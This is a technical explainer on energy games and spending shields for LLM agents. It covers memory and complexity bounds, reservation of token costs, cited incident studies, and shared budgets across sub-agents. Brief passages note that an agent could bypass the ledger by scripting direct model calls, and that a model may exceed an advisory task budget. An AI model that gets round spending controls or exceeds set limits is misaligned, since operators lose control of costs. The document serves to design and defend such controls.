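The most permissive shield sometimes needs all *U* + 1 memory states. Suppose the shield for the agent that uses 1 unit per search has the same memory state for balances of 7 and 8. It then gives the same answers to the next eight requests from either balance. Allowing all eight would exceed a balance of 7, and blocking any of them would refuse a search that a balance of 8 covers. The same argument applies to any two balances, so each balance needs its own state. An operator who is willing to block some actions that the balance would cover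 can use fewer states, for example by counting in larger units.

Income could push the balance above any fixed *U*, but the shield can stop counting at *U*, as though the budget had a weak upper limit. The cap still holds if *U* is at least as large as the largest finite threshold, because the true balance is always at least as high as the recorded one. However, the agent can't use income that would raise the recorded balance above *U*.

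### A fallback that doesn't need the balance

A shield that tracks the balance can still use the memoryless strategy as a fallback. If the shield loses its connection to the ledger in the middle of a run, the balance is at or above the minimum initial credit of the agent's current position, because the shield has maintained this at every position so far. From then on, taking the action with the smallest threshold at each decision point is safe without checking the balance again. The shield only needs a table with one action per position, which Anand and colleagues extract from the thresholds in a single pass over the edges.

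The operator still needs to keep the thresholds or the table, not just a list of the positions from which some cap is sufficient. Dorfman and Zwick proved that even when every position in a mean-payoff game is known to have value zero, finding the optimal strategies is as hard as solving a game from scratch, up to a polynomial factor. Having suitable potentials as well removes this difficulty, and in an energy game the minimum initial credits serve as these potentials.

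In the shop, the fallback table has two entries: stop at D, and hand over to a human at C. If the ledger fails while an order is open, the agent waits for the user to pay or dispute, uses the unit the shield kept in reserve to hand any complaint to a human, and opens no more orders.

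## When a strategy has to remember more

The fallback table works because one fixed action per position is enough to keep a single balance from falling below zero. This is no longer true if the balance can also be too high, if the agent has to finish its task, if it has several budgets, or if the shield lacks information about something that affects later resource use. A shield may then need memory just to stay within the limits, not only to give the agent more freedom.

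### When a high balance is also a failure

Suppose an agent runs a storeroom with space for one pallet. At every step, it either accepts a pallet (+1) or ships one (−1). The corresponding game has a single position with two loops, and the balance must stay between 0 and a strict upper limit of 1. Both memoryless strategies lose, because always accepting overfills the room by the second delivery and always shipping soon runs out of pallets. Alternating wins, but it needs one bit of memory to record whether the room is full.

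The proof that memoryless strategies are enough fails here because a higher balance makes more withdrawals possible but rules out some deposits. The set of balances from which player 1 can win may have a gap. Suppose an agent manages a storeroom with space for 40 boxes and has to accept either a delivery of 30 boxes or a collection of 30. The delivery fits if the room contains at most 10 boxes, and the collection works if it contains at least 30. With 20 boxes, the agent can accept neither. An action that leads to this choice can be safe at low balances, unsafe at medium ones and safe again at high ones, so the shield has to store a whole set of balances for the action.

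Finding these sets can be hard. Bouyer and colleagues showed in 2008 that deciding whether player 1 can win under a strict limit is EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can solve the problem in time exponential in the length of the input, but no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. The problem is hard because a limit written with *n* digits allows up to 10ⁿ balances, and each may require a different move. The computation is easy when the limit is small, as in a storeroom with forty spaces.

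The memory can grow just as fast. In *Average-energy games*, Bouyer and colleagues give an example where the only moves are adding one unit and removing *U* units. Suppose a storeroom holds at most forty boxes, boxes arrive one at a time, and the only van takes exactly forty. Starting from empty, the agent has to accept forty boxes, call the van, and repeat. Any other order breaks a limit, so the agent has to count from 0 to 40, which takes 41 memory states. In general, a strategy may need *U* + 1 states to stay within the limits, and that number is exponential in the number of digits of *U*.

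Attackers may need as much memory as the shield. In a second example by Bouyer and colleagues, player 2 adds or subtracts one unit, and player 1 replies by adding one, doing nothing, or subtracting *U*. Player 2 keeps adding units until the balance reaches *U*. Player 1 then has to subtract *U*, because player 2's next unit would otherwise push the balance over the limit. This leaves a balance of 0, and player 2 wins by subtracting one. Testing with fixed responses is enough for a plain cap but can miss an attack on a strict limit, so a tester may have to try attacks that keep a count.

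### Tasks that have to finish

A shield that enforces only a budget lets an agent work forever without finishing. Suppose an agent with a balance of 0 can either do a small job that earns 1 unit, which it can repeat, or complete the task by buying a report for 5 units. To finish without overspending, it has to do five jobs and then buy the report. A memoryless strategy either buys the report at once and overspends, or does small jobs forever.

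A higher balance still never hurts here, so the earlier proof fails for a different reason. Always taking the edge with the smallest threshold protects the balance, but it may never bring the agent closer to its goal. For example, the agent can safely take one more small job at any balance, but it loses if it keeps taking them forever.

For the same reason, this task has no most permissive shield. A shield could allow up to ten unnecessary jobs and still guarantee that the agent buys the report, but the same is true of any higher limit. A shield with no limit could not guarantee the purchase. An operator can solve this by setting a deadline, such as fifty actions. Each action before the goal then uses one unit of a second budget, so an agent that never exceeds that budget reaches the goal in time.

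Hélouët, Markey and Raha (2019), in *Reachability Games with Relaxed Energy Constraints*, studied how much harder a budget becomes when the agent also has a goal. With a lower limit alone, it becomes hardly any harder, because they can turn the game into one without a goal:

1. Delete every position from which player 1 couldn't force play to the goal even with an unlimited balance.
2. Replace all moves out of the goal with a free loop.
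3. Subtract a tiny amount from every other weight, and add one unit to the starting credit to make up for it.

A play that never reaches the goal now loses a little extra energy on every move, so the agent can survive such a play only if its loops otherwise gain energy. In the original game, the agent can follow the same strategy until it either reaches the goal or has enough energy to go there directly. A direct route takes at most |V| − 1 moves, so (|V| − 1)·W energy is always enough. The agent needs two fixed tables, one for gaining energy and one for reaching the goal, and an energy level at which to switch between them. The report example has two positions and a largest weight of 5, so the agent switches at 5.

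An allowance with a weak upper limit can require more careful counting. In an example by Hélouët and colleagues, the allowance holds at most 5 units, and the agent needs all 5 to reach the goal. From its current position, the agent can take either of two loops. The first adds 2, subtracts 2 and adds 1, and the second adds 2, subtracts 5 and adds 5.

| Balance before the loop | After the first loop | After the second loop |
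|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Overdrawn |
| 1 | 2 | Overdrawn |
| 2 | 3 | Overdrawn |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |

The first loop alone never raises the agent's balance above 4, because at 4 the allowance overflows and the extra unit is lost. The second loop overdraws the allowance if the agent takes it too early. Starting from 0, the agent has to take the first loop at least three times, then the second loop, and then go to the goal. It makes all three choices at the same position, where only the balance differs. If the agent only had to avoid overdrawing the allowance, it could repeat the first loop forever.

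In a larger example, loop number *i* uses *i* units, refills the balance to the full allowance, and then draws it down to *i* + 1. Each loop therefore raises the balance by at most one unit. The agent has to take all the loops in order before it has enough units to reach the goal, which uses the whole allowance.

Hélouët and colleagues also consider soft upper limits, which the balance may exceed for a while. For example, a storeroom might keep extra boxes in the corridor for up to three nights. They limit the total number of violations, the number in a row, or the total excess, and they keep a strict maximum above the soft one. Their results compare as follows, where "no opponent" means that player 1 makes every choice.

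| Upper limit | Finish, no opponent | Finish, with an opponent | Run forever, no opponent | Run forever, with an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Polynomial time | NP ∩ coNP | Polynomial time | NP ∩ coNP |
| Weak | Polynomial time | coNP | Polynomial time | NP ∩ coNP |
| Strict | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Soft | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

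A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with polynomial storage, but probably not in polynomial time. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof. Lu, Xiao and Fang's polynomial-time algorithm now covers all three entries in NP ∩ coNP. Softening a strict limit doesn't move the problem into an easier class, because the agent must still keep its balance near a maximum and must also count violations.

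### Several budgets at once

An operator may want to cap tokens, money and tool calls separately. Each edge then carries one weight per budget, and player 1 loses as soon as any balance falls below zero. For example, an agent might be able to buy a search credit for a dollar or sell one back at the same price. In credits and dollars, buying has weights (+1, −1) and selling has weights (−1, +1). Repeating either action eventually drains a budget of any starting size. An agent that starts with one unit in total can go on forever only by alternating between the two.

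An agent may need memory even when nothing adds to its budgets. Suppose it has one unit of tokens and one of money. The user sends either a long document, which uses up the token unit, or a question that needs a paid database, which uses up the money unit. The agent must then write an answer, using one unit from either budget. It can always do this, but only if it remembers which budget the user drained. A memoryless strategy would always draw on the same budget, and the user could drain that one first.

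With two budgets, there may be no single smallest balance that is enough to win. Credits of (1, 0) and (0, 1) can both be enough, although neither is larger than the other, and the strategy may have to take a different edge from each. The minimum initial credit is therefore a list of combinations. *Generalized Mean-payoff and Energy Games* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) gives a game that player 1 can win with credits of (2, 1) or (3, 0), but not with (2, 0).

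The same example shows how an attacker can benefit from memory. With credits of (2, 0), player 1 can beat an opponent who always takes the same branch, whether left or right. But an opponent who goes right first and then left wins, because player 1's reply to the first move leaves credits of (1, 1), which aren't enough for the second. If no starting credit is enough for player 1, the opponent can win from every credit with one fixed response per position. A tester can therefore use fixed responses to show that no budget is enough for a workflow, but these responses may miss an attack that works against a particular set of caps.

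Chatterjee and colleagues also proved that finite memory is always enough for player 1. In any endless play that follows a winning strategy, the balances are whole numbers and never negative, so the play must at some point return to an earlier position with every balance at least as high as before. From there, player 1 can act as though it were still the earlier visit. Cutting every play at such a return leaves a finite tree of plays, which a machine with finitely many states can follow. The tree can be very large. According to *Energy mean-payoff games* (2019), exponential memory is always enough for player 1, and sometimes necessary, when its starting credit is unlimited.

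With several budgets, checking whether a given starting credit is enough is much harder than checking whether some starting credit would be enough. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that checking whether some credit would be enough is coNP-complete. Jurdziński, Lazić and Schmitz (2015) proved in *Fixed-Dimensional Energy Games are in Pseudo-Polynomial Time* that checking a given credit is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time is doubly exponential. Operators face the harder problem because they want to know whether their particular caps are enough.

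Most of this growth comes from the number of budgets. If that number is fixed, an algorithm by Jurdziński and colleagues answers the operator's question in time polynomial in the number of positions, the largest weight and the largest starting credit, but the degree rises steeply with each added budget. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the problem is still hard if player 1 is restricted to memoryless strategies, since deciding whether a winning one exists is NP-complete even with two budgets.

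These bounds allow the balances to grow without limit. If the agent only spends, its balances never exceed the caps, and the expanded graph is finite. It now records every balance and has one extra position for failure. With caps U₁, U₂ and U₃, the number of combinations of position and balances is

|V| · (U₁ + 1) · (U₂ + 1) · (U₃ + 1).

Consider a workflow with 100 positions and caps of a million tokens, $100 and fifty calls, counted in finer or coarser units.

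| Units for tokens and money | Token values | Money values | Call values | Combinations | Memory for the balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens, cents | 1,000,001 | 10,001 | 51 | 51 trillion | 40 bits |
| Thousands of tokens, cents | 1,001 | 10,001 | 51 | 51 billion | 30 bits |
| Tens of thousands of tokens, dollars | 101 | 101 | 51 | 52 million | 20 bits |

In every row, the shield needs very little memory while running. The calculation before the run is the obstacle, and only the one in the last row looks manageable on an ordinary computer. But that row counts in whole dollars, so rounding up would turn a two-cent search into a one-dollar charge.

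Many agents don't need the expanded graph, even with several budgets. If stopping is always free and the shield deducts every charge in advance, one counter per budget is enough, as it is with a single budget. The expanded graph is necessary only when an action can lead to later spending and the agent can choose which budget that spending comes from.

Attackers have budgets too, since sending messages and placing orders costs money. *Energy Games with Resource-Bounded Environments* (Kupferman and Shamash Halevy, 2022) lets player 1 win if player 2 runs out of energy first. In one example, player 2 raises both players' balances by one unit as many times as it likes. Player 1 then has to lower both balances the same number of times before forcing player 2 to spend a unit it no longer has. No finite memory is enough for player 1, because player 2 can always choose a larger number than the memory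 can hold.

Kupferman and Shamash Halevy proved that an algorithm can determine the winner if each side has one budget, but not if either side has more than one. The problem becomes solvable again if one side's balances have a maximum. An operator can also assume that the attacker's budget never runs out. This may block some actions that would have stayed within budget, but it never risks exceeding the cap.

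### Hidden facts

So far, the shield could always observe the current position. In practice, how much of the budget an action uses may depend on something the shield can't observe, such as what a user intends to do next. Suppose a user complains to the shop about a damaged order. An honest user is satisfied with a refund, which uses 4 units. A dishonest one follows the refund with a second claim, and even handing that claim to a human uses 1 more. The agent has 5 units and can use 1 to ask for a photo of the damage, which only an honest user can supply.

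After the request, the complaint is still open and the balance is 4, whether or not a photo arrived. With a photo, the shield can allow the refund. Without one, it has to block the refund, since nothing would be left for the second claim. If the shield doesn't record the answer, it has to send every complaint to a human, and asking for the photo was a waste of a unit. (If users can forge photos, the graph is wrong, and the operator has to let dishonest users supply one too.)

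In a game with partial observation, player 1 sees only a signal that several positions may share. If the charges are hidden too, two plays that look the same can end in different positions with different balances. *The Fixed Initial Credit Problem for Partial-Observation Energy Games is Ack-complete* (Pérez, 2019) describes the record player 1 then needs, which lists every position the play might have reached and the lowest balance possible at each. Higher balances at the same position don't matter, because player 1 has to be ready for the lowest.

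This record keeps a separate balance for each possible position, so one budget behaves like many. To decide whether a given starting credit is enough, the method follows the records until one contains a negative balance or is at least as good as an earlier one. Such a sequence always ends, but it can be extremely long. Pérez proved that the problem is Ackermann-complete, which means that the time it needs can grow as fast as the Ackermann function. In the paper's version, F₀(*x*) = *x* + 1, each Fᵢ₊₁(*x*) applies Fᵢ to *x* a total of *x* + 1 times, and the Ackermann function is Fₓ(*x*). Its value at 2 is 23, while its value at 3 has so many digits that the number of digits is itself more than 10²⁰ digits long.

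Whether some starting credit would be enough is harder still to determine. The question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every game. *Energy Mean Payoff Games Imperfect Information* proves this, and also shows that both questions become EXPTIME-complete if player 1 can see the weight of every move, a restriction that is useful for a spending cap.

A shield with an up-to-date ledger meets this condition, because it reads each charge as it occurs. It may not know the position, but it does know the balance. All it needs to store is the set of positions that fit its observations, together with that balance. After each action, it

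1. finds every position the action could have led to from the current set,
2. keeps those that fit the new signal and the charge in the ledger, and
3. updates the balance.

A graph with |V| positions has 2^|V| sets of positions, so with a cap of *U* the shield has at most

2^|V| · (*U* + 1)

states of knowledge. For a graph with 20 positions and a cap of 1,000 units, this is about a billion. The number is far smaller if the shield can see the stage of the task and only the user's intent is hidden. With 100 stages and two possible intents, the shield may consider either intent possible or both, so there are three sets per stage. A cap of 1,000 then gives 100 · 3 · 1,001 = 300,300 states.

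A cap also reduces the memory needed when charges stay hidden. Each position is then either impossible or has a lowest balance between 0 and *U*, so there are at most (*U* + 2)^|V| records without a negative balance. This is still exponential, but far below Ackermann growth, which depends on balances that can rise without limit.

### Why the position and the balances are enough

If the shield can see the position, finite caps settle how much it has to remember. On the expanded graph, every move that would break a limit leads to the failure position, so player 1 only has to avoid that position. A simple marking procedure finds out where this is possible:

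1. Mark the failure position.
2. Mark a position of player 2 if at least one of its moves leads to a marked position.
3. Mark a position of player 1 if all of its moves lead to marked positions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Player 2 can force a failure from any marked position. At an unmarked position, player 1 always has a move to another unmarked position on their own turn, and player 2 has no move to a marked one on theirs. Player 1 can therefore choose one such move in advance for each unmarked position and never fail. This strategy is memoryless on the expanded graph, so in the original game it has to remember only the balances. The same argument works for a strict limit and for several budgets, and the procedure takes time proportional to the size of the expanded graph. A shield that allows every move to an unmarked position is also the most permissive one.

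For the storeroom with space for one pallet, the expanded graph has three positions: empty, full and failure. The strategy of accepting a pallet when the room is empty and shipping one when it is full now has a fixed choice at each position.

A task that has to finish needs a different calculation, starting from the goal, which gets rank 0. A position where player 1 moves gets rank *k* + 1 if the lowest rank player 1 can move to is *k*. A position where player 2 moves gets rank *k* + 1 if every move leads to a ranked position and the highest of those ranks is *k*. Positions from which player 1 can't force play to the goal get no rank. Always moving to a lower rank is a memoryless strategy, and it reaches the goal in at most as many moves as the starting position's rank. In the report example, the agent can treat any balance above 5 as 5. A balance of 5 then has rank 1, because the agent can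 buy the report in one move, and a balance of 0 has rank 6, because the agent must do five small jobs before buying it.

Some duties keep recurring, such as reporting to a supervisor. For these, Chatterjee and Doyen (2010) showed in *Energy Parity Games* that *n*·*d*·*W* memory states are enough under a lower limit alone, where *n* is the number of positions, *d* the number of priority levels that describe the duties, and *W* the largest weight. In *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games*, Le Roux and Pauly (2016) used an expanded graph to prove that remembering the balance is enough for player 1 under a weak upper limit.

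All these arguments require the original graph and the caps to be finite. If positions can include an unlimited stack of unfinished tasks, both questions about starting credit are undecidable even for one budget, according to *Infinite-State Energy Games* (2014).

When facts are hidden but charges are visible, the same marking works if each position is replaced by the set of positions that fit what the shield has observed. The shield can't determine that set from the ledger alone, because the ledger records charges but not answers. In the complaint example, the ledger shows 4 units whether or not the photo arrived, so the shield has to store one more bit to decide whether to allow the refund.

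## Charging for an action before its price is known

The shields described so far deduct a known weight for every action. The price of a language model call isn't known in advance, because it depends on how much text the model generates, but the shield has to decide whether to allow the call before it starts. It can set aside the highest possible price before the call, then charge the actual price afterward and return the rest. This method is called reservation and settlement.

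### Reserving the highest possible price

Model providers charge one rate for input tokens, the text sent to the model, and a higher one for output tokens, the text it generates. The shield can count the input in advance and set a maximum for the output. If the input has *n* tokens, the output may have at most *m*, and the rates are p and q, the highest possible price is

*h* = *n*·p + *m*·q.

The shield then handles each call in four steps:

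1. Count the input and work out *h*.
2. Refuse the call if the balance is below *h*. Otherwise subtract *h*.
3. Send the call with *m* as its output maximum.
4. Read the actual number of output tokens from the provider's usage report, work out the actual price *a*, and add *h* − *a* back to the balance.

Suppose input costs $3 per million tokens and output costs $15 per million. An agent with a budget of 10 cents wants to send 8,000 tokens and receive at most 4,000. The input costs 2.4 cents and the output at most 6, so *h* is 8.4 cents.

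| Step | Change (cents) | Balance (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10.0 |
| Reserve the input and 4,000 output tokens | −8.4 | 1.6 |
| The model generates 1,000 tokens, so return the price of the other 3,000 | +4.5 | 6.1 |

The call cost 3.9 cents. If the agent now requests a second call of the same size, the shield blocks it, because the remaining 6.1 cents don't cover 8.4.

Many budget tools check only after each call and stop the agent once its money has run out. Such a tool would allow the second call because the balance is still positive. If the model then generated all 4,000 tokens, the balance would fall to −2.3 cents. Checking only after each call can let one call overshoot the budget by almost the full price of the most expensive call.

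Instead of refusing the second call, the shield could allow it with a lower maximum output. After the input cost is subtracted, 3.7 cents would remain, enough for 2,466 output tokens. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a library for LLM agents that limits each response to the tokens left in the budget. The shield has to subtract the input cost first, or a long prompt could exceed the budget by itself. A lower maximum makes the answer more likely to break off partway.

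### Overruns in practice

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which users of 21 open-source agent projects reported runaway costs. One user lost about 2,000 euros. Another spent $235 in four days on a coding agent that kept summarising its own history.

Khan chose projects with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub that had either a budget setting or a reported issue about excessive spending. Searches for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop" gave 167 candidates. Khan kept the 110 that reported a loss or a jump in token use, described how the failure happened, or drew an acknowledgement from the project's maintainers. These consist of the 63 incidents, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

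A second person, who had not seen Khan's labels, sorted the entries into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' comments and feature requests. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.837, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the count of 63 comes from a separate grouping that the second person did not score, so it is less certain than a kappa of 0.837 would imply. They agreed only moderately on what caused each overrun, with a kappa of 0.44. The largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, involves agents that kept retrying something that failed.

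Khan looked for projects with signs of budget trouble, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur, but not how common they are. As a check, Khan searched 20 popular agent projects chosen without budget keywords and found likely cases in 12. Only one person classified these cases, often from an issue's title and first comment.

Khan also reproduced one of the retry loops with live models and a cap of 2 cents. Khan tested five existing controls, three that limit the number of steps and two that check the cost after each call. Spending exceeded the cap in all 30 runs with each of them, and in none with Khan's own program, which reserves money before each call. The 30 runs were almost identical because Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's answers, so they count for little more than one observation. A further 160 runs, on two models and at several levels of randomness, are better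 evidence. In these runs, the program never exceeded the cap or wrongly refused a call.

A third test used a cap of about half a cent. Step limits let spending reach as much as 1,395 percent of the cap, since a step can cost almost anything. With Claude Haiku 4.5, spending reached 168 percent of the cap under the two tools that check afterwards. Khan's program refused that model's first call, so the agent spent nothing and did no work.

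Most of the program is unnecessary for a single agent. A four-line Python counter using the same estimates also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs. The theory predicts this for an agent that can stop for free and pays for everything in advance.

The main drawback is the size of the reservations. Khan puts them at 4 to 6 times the actual cost with the default estimates. Across 5,190 calls the average was 6.20 and the median 2.51, so a minority of very large overestimates pulls the average up. In a test with 40 small tasks and a cap of 5 cents, the program served 22 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more calls at the average price, but reservations were 5.64 times the actual price, or a little over 1 cent per call, so no further call fitted.

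Khan reduced the median to 2.11 with an adaptive estimator, and to between 1.0 and 1.1 by counting tokens with a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Counting tokens added about 1 to 2 seconds per call and can correct only the input side, so an agent whose answers are much shorter than the maximum will still reserve too much.

### What makes the estimate valid

Reservation keeps spending within the cap only if *h* is at least the amount the provider charges. The input count must not be an underestimate, the provider must enforce the output maximum, and its rates must not rise during the run. Settlement also requires accurate usage reports, and the agent must not be able to spend money outside the ledger.

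Khan's program uses the number of bytes in the request as an upper estimate of the input tokens, since a token of ordinary text has at least one byte. But providers may add text, for example when they expand the descriptions of tools, so the program doubles the estimate for Anthropic's models. The worst case Khan found was a request with nested tool descriptions, where the true count was 1.88 times the undoubled estimate, so doubling was only just enough. A simpler version of the program underestimated such requests and spent 168 percent of the cap on one model and 153 percent on another.

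OpenAI's token-counting service returns the exact number of input tokens before a call, including those for tools, images and formatting. Tokenizers that run on the operator's own computer miss some of these. The shield has to count again before every call because the input usually grows as the conversation goes on.

If the provider reports too few tokens, the shield returns too much money to the balance. Khan simulated this with data from real calls. When the reports showed half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 runs exceeded the cap, and the average excess was 14 percent. When they showed a fifth of the true cost, every run exceeded the cap, by 138 percent on average. Checking the ledger against the provider's actual bill after every third call reduced that average to 23 percent.

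An operator who doesn't trust the reports can charge the full reservation every time. The cap then holds without the reports, but the agent runs out of budget much sooner. The operator can also apply this rule to a single call whose report never arrives, which can happen when the operator cancels a response while the model is still writing.

A reservation limits spending only if the agent can't bypass it. In Khan's program, any code that can create a new budget can be used to get more money, so Khan restricts creation to a short list of trusted files. The shield should also be the only program with the password for the provider's service. Otherwise the agent could write a script that calls the model directly, and the ledger would not record the charge.

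### Hidden reasoning tokens

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. Providers charge for this reasoning as output, but often show only a summary or nothing at all. According to Khan, the hidden reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. Khan says the output maximum does not limit this reasoning, and concludes that reservation cannot be the main safeguard for such models.

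The current documentation of two large providers contradicts this. OpenAI's output maximum covers reasoning, visible text and hidden formatting tokens together. Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* page describes a hard limit on thinking and response combined. For these models, the formula for *h* works unchanged as long as *m* is the limit on all generated tokens. Khan also names DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini, whose limits an operator would have to check separately.

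Khan recommends the providers' own reasoning controls as a stronger cap, but several of these controls don't enforce a limit. Anthropic describes its effort setting, which makes a model think more or less, as soft guidance. An older setting gives the model a target number of thinking tokens, which the model may not match exactly, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking* page.

Even the hard limit applies to each request separately, so an agent that makes twenty calls can use twenty times the maximum. Anthropic has a separate setting that covers a series of calls and gives the model a running count of the tokens it has left. But Anthropic's *Task budgets* page describes this budget as advisory, and the model may exceed it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. An operator who wants a firm cap on the whole run still needs a ledger that adds up the tokens used by each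 call.

If the maximum is too low, the model can reach it while still reasoning, and the operator then pays for a response with no visible answer. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output when first trying these models. At the rate of $15 per million tokens used above, the operator would have to reserve at least 37.5 cents for the output of every call. A typical call that generates 2,000 tokens would cost 3 cents, less than a twelfth of that reservation.

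OpenAI also offers a "pro" mode, which does more work for each answer, and charges for all of that work. Before relying on the output maximum in this mode, an operator should confirm that it covers all of that work.

### Several calls at once

An agent may split a task among several sub-agents that run at the same time. If they share a budget, checking the balance before each call is not enough. Suppose three sub-agents each check the balance, find enough for one call, and start. Each check was correct when it was made, but together the calls may exceed the budget.

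Khan reproduced this with three sub-agents and a shared cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each call was estimated to cost 31 units and actually cost 23. All three sub-agents passed the check before any of them recorded its spending, and they spent 69 units in total.

| How the sub-agents use the budget | Cap | Calls allowed | Units spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
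| Shared, check first and record later | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared, reserve under a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Split into three equal parts | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Split into three equal parts | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A fifth version, written in a different programming language with a shared budget and a lock, also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs. As in the earlier test, the runs were nearly identical, so the counts show how the failure happens but do not measure how often it would happen elsewhere. Eleven of the 110 catalogue entries involve this kind of delegation.

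The lock makes the reservation atomic, so no other call can read or change the balance between the check and the subtraction. The first sub-agent reserves 31 units and leaves 29, so the other two fail the check. Once the first call had settled at 23 units, the balance was 37, enough for a second reservation, so a shield that queued calls instead of refusing them would have allowed two of the three.

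Splitting the budget avoids the shared balance altogether. When an agent hands over part of its budget, the shield deducts that part from the agent's own balance. If the parent keeps *r*₀ and the sub-agents receive *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃, then

*r*₀ + *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ = the old balance,

and nobody can spend the same money twice. The drawback is that money in one part can't help another. With a cap of 60, each sub-agent got 20 units and could not reserve 31, so none of them did any work.

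The split also has to reject invalid amounts. Sikaroudi reports that an early version of Concordat accepted negative ones, so an agent that gave a sub-agent −10 units would have raised its own allowance by 10. The current version rejects negative amounts and prevents a sub-agent from having an unlimited budget when its parent's is limited.

Khan wrote the main program in Rust, whose compiler can ensure that a value has only one owner at a time. The compiler rejects code that copies a budget, spends it twice, or uses it after giving it away. The lock in Python protected the cap equally well, but it works only if the programmer remembers to use it. Having the compiler check budgets therefore seems worthwhile in a system with many sub-agents, though it is a weak reason to rewrite a single agent in Rust.

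### When nobody knows whether the call went through

Khan's budget exists in the memory of one running program. If that program crashes during a call, the operator may not know whether the provider received the request. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, presents a system for running LLM agents that stores reservations in a database to deal with this. The system handles an action with outside effects as follows:

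1. It checks that the action could fit the budget. This check sets nothing aside, so it can reject an action but cannot guarantee one.
2. In a single database transaction, it records the intended action and reserves the most that the action could use.
3. It checks the agent's permissions again and contacts the provider.
4. It records whether the action succeeded, failed or has an unknown outcome.
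5. It settles the reservation.

If the system can confirm that the request never left, it returns the whole reservation. If the request may have gone out and no better measurement exists, it charges the maximum. It also doesn't retry automatically, since the first request may have worked and the operator could pay twice. Zhang tested crashes at six points in this process, and the system passed every test by letting at most one request reach the provider.

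Agent libOS also handles sub-agents differently from Khan's split. It charges every action to the agent that took it and to every agent above it, so sub-agents can share a budget without dividing it in advance. No money gets stuck in an unused share, but one busy sub-agent can use up what the others needed unless it has a lower limit of its own.

Zhang's counters measure tokens and calls, and Zhang notes that they don't record what the provider bills. One reason is that the system counts a call once even if it takes several attempts. In one evaluation, 189 calls took 195 attempts. To cap spending, a shield should reserve the price of every attempt it permits, so a call with up to three attempts needs 3*h* if the provider might charge for all of them.

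### Upper bounds as weights

Reservation turns an action with an unknown price into two moves of an energy game. Player 1 takes an edge of weight −*h*, then Player 2 chooses the refund, which may be zero. Because the shield must allow for a zero refund, value iteration gives the same threshold as for a single edge of weight −*h*.

The proof that the shield never overspends needs only one more line. Suppose the next position requires a balance of f(*v*) and the shield allows the call at balance *r*, so that *r* − *h* ≥ f(*v*). The actual price *a* is at most *h*. After settlement the balance is therefore

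*r* − *a* ≥ *r* − *h* ≥ f(*v*).

If the balance has a strict upper limit, the shield also has to check the lowest possible price, because a lower price than expected may leave the balance above that limit.

To stay safe, the shield refuses some actions that the balance would have covered. Suppose that opening an order in the shop usually costs 2 units but can cost 4. The threshold rises from 3 to 5 to cover the highest price and a possible handover to a human. With a balance of 4, the shield refuses the order, although the usual price would have left enough for the handover. Safety requires this refusal if the price really can reach 4, but the refusal is unnecessary if 4 is an overestimate and the true maximum is 2.

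Cautious estimates can also make a whole task look impossible. An order the user pays for gains one unit at the usual price but loses one at the highest price. This matters little in the shop, where the agent can stop at any time. But if the agent had to keep taking orders, value iteration would return infinity at the highest price, although a starting balance of 3 is enough at the usual one. The operator should try a lower output maximum or a better token count before giving up on such a task.

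The shield needs a little more memory than before, because it must store the reservation for each call in progress, along with the balance, to calculate how much to return when the call ends. With a budget of a million tokens, ten simultaneous calls add 200 bits. The decision about the next call still depends only on the position and the unreserved balance, provided the calls already running can't lead to further charges. If they can, the position must also record which calls are still open.

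## Costs that grow with the conversation

Reservation covers the price of one call, but in most agents the same call costs more each time. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the program around it has to resend the conversation for each new action. This input, called the context, includes the instructions, the user's messages, the tool results and the model's own earlier text. Some providers will store the conversation, but OpenAI, for example, still bills all the earlier input tokens in a stored chain again with each new response.

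Each edge in an energy game has a fixed weight, so it can't accurately represent a web search if the agent has to reread the first nineteen searches when it makes the twentieth.

### How fast the total grows

Suppose the first call has P input tokens, each call adds T tokens of model text and tool results, and the program removes nothing. Call number *n* then has P + (*n* − 1)·T input tokens. Over N calls, the total is

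N·P + (0 + 1 + … + (N − 1))·T = N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T.

With P = 1,000, T = 500 and N = 20, this gives 20,000 + 95,000 = 115,000 tokens. If the program retained nothing between calls, the total would be 20,000. Doubling the run to 40 calls raises the total to 430,000, almost four times as much. Early text adds the most tokens, because the program resends a tool result that arrives after the first of 20 calls with each of the other 19.

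Real agents often carry much more. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that steps that lengthened the context added about 1,500 to 2,700 tokens on average. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) reports that one heavy user's 54,170 calls had 4.45 billion input tokens, or about 82,000 per call.

The number of calls is also hard to predict. In *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026), the same task with the same settings took from 7 to 18 turns. The T term, which covers the history, is 21·T for 7 calls and 153·T for 18, over seven times as much. An average of past runs is therefore a poor guide to the cap a task needs.

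The formula describes agents that keep their full history. *Green SARC* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth for such agents, but finds slower growth in 8,902 recorded chat conversations.

### What cached prices change

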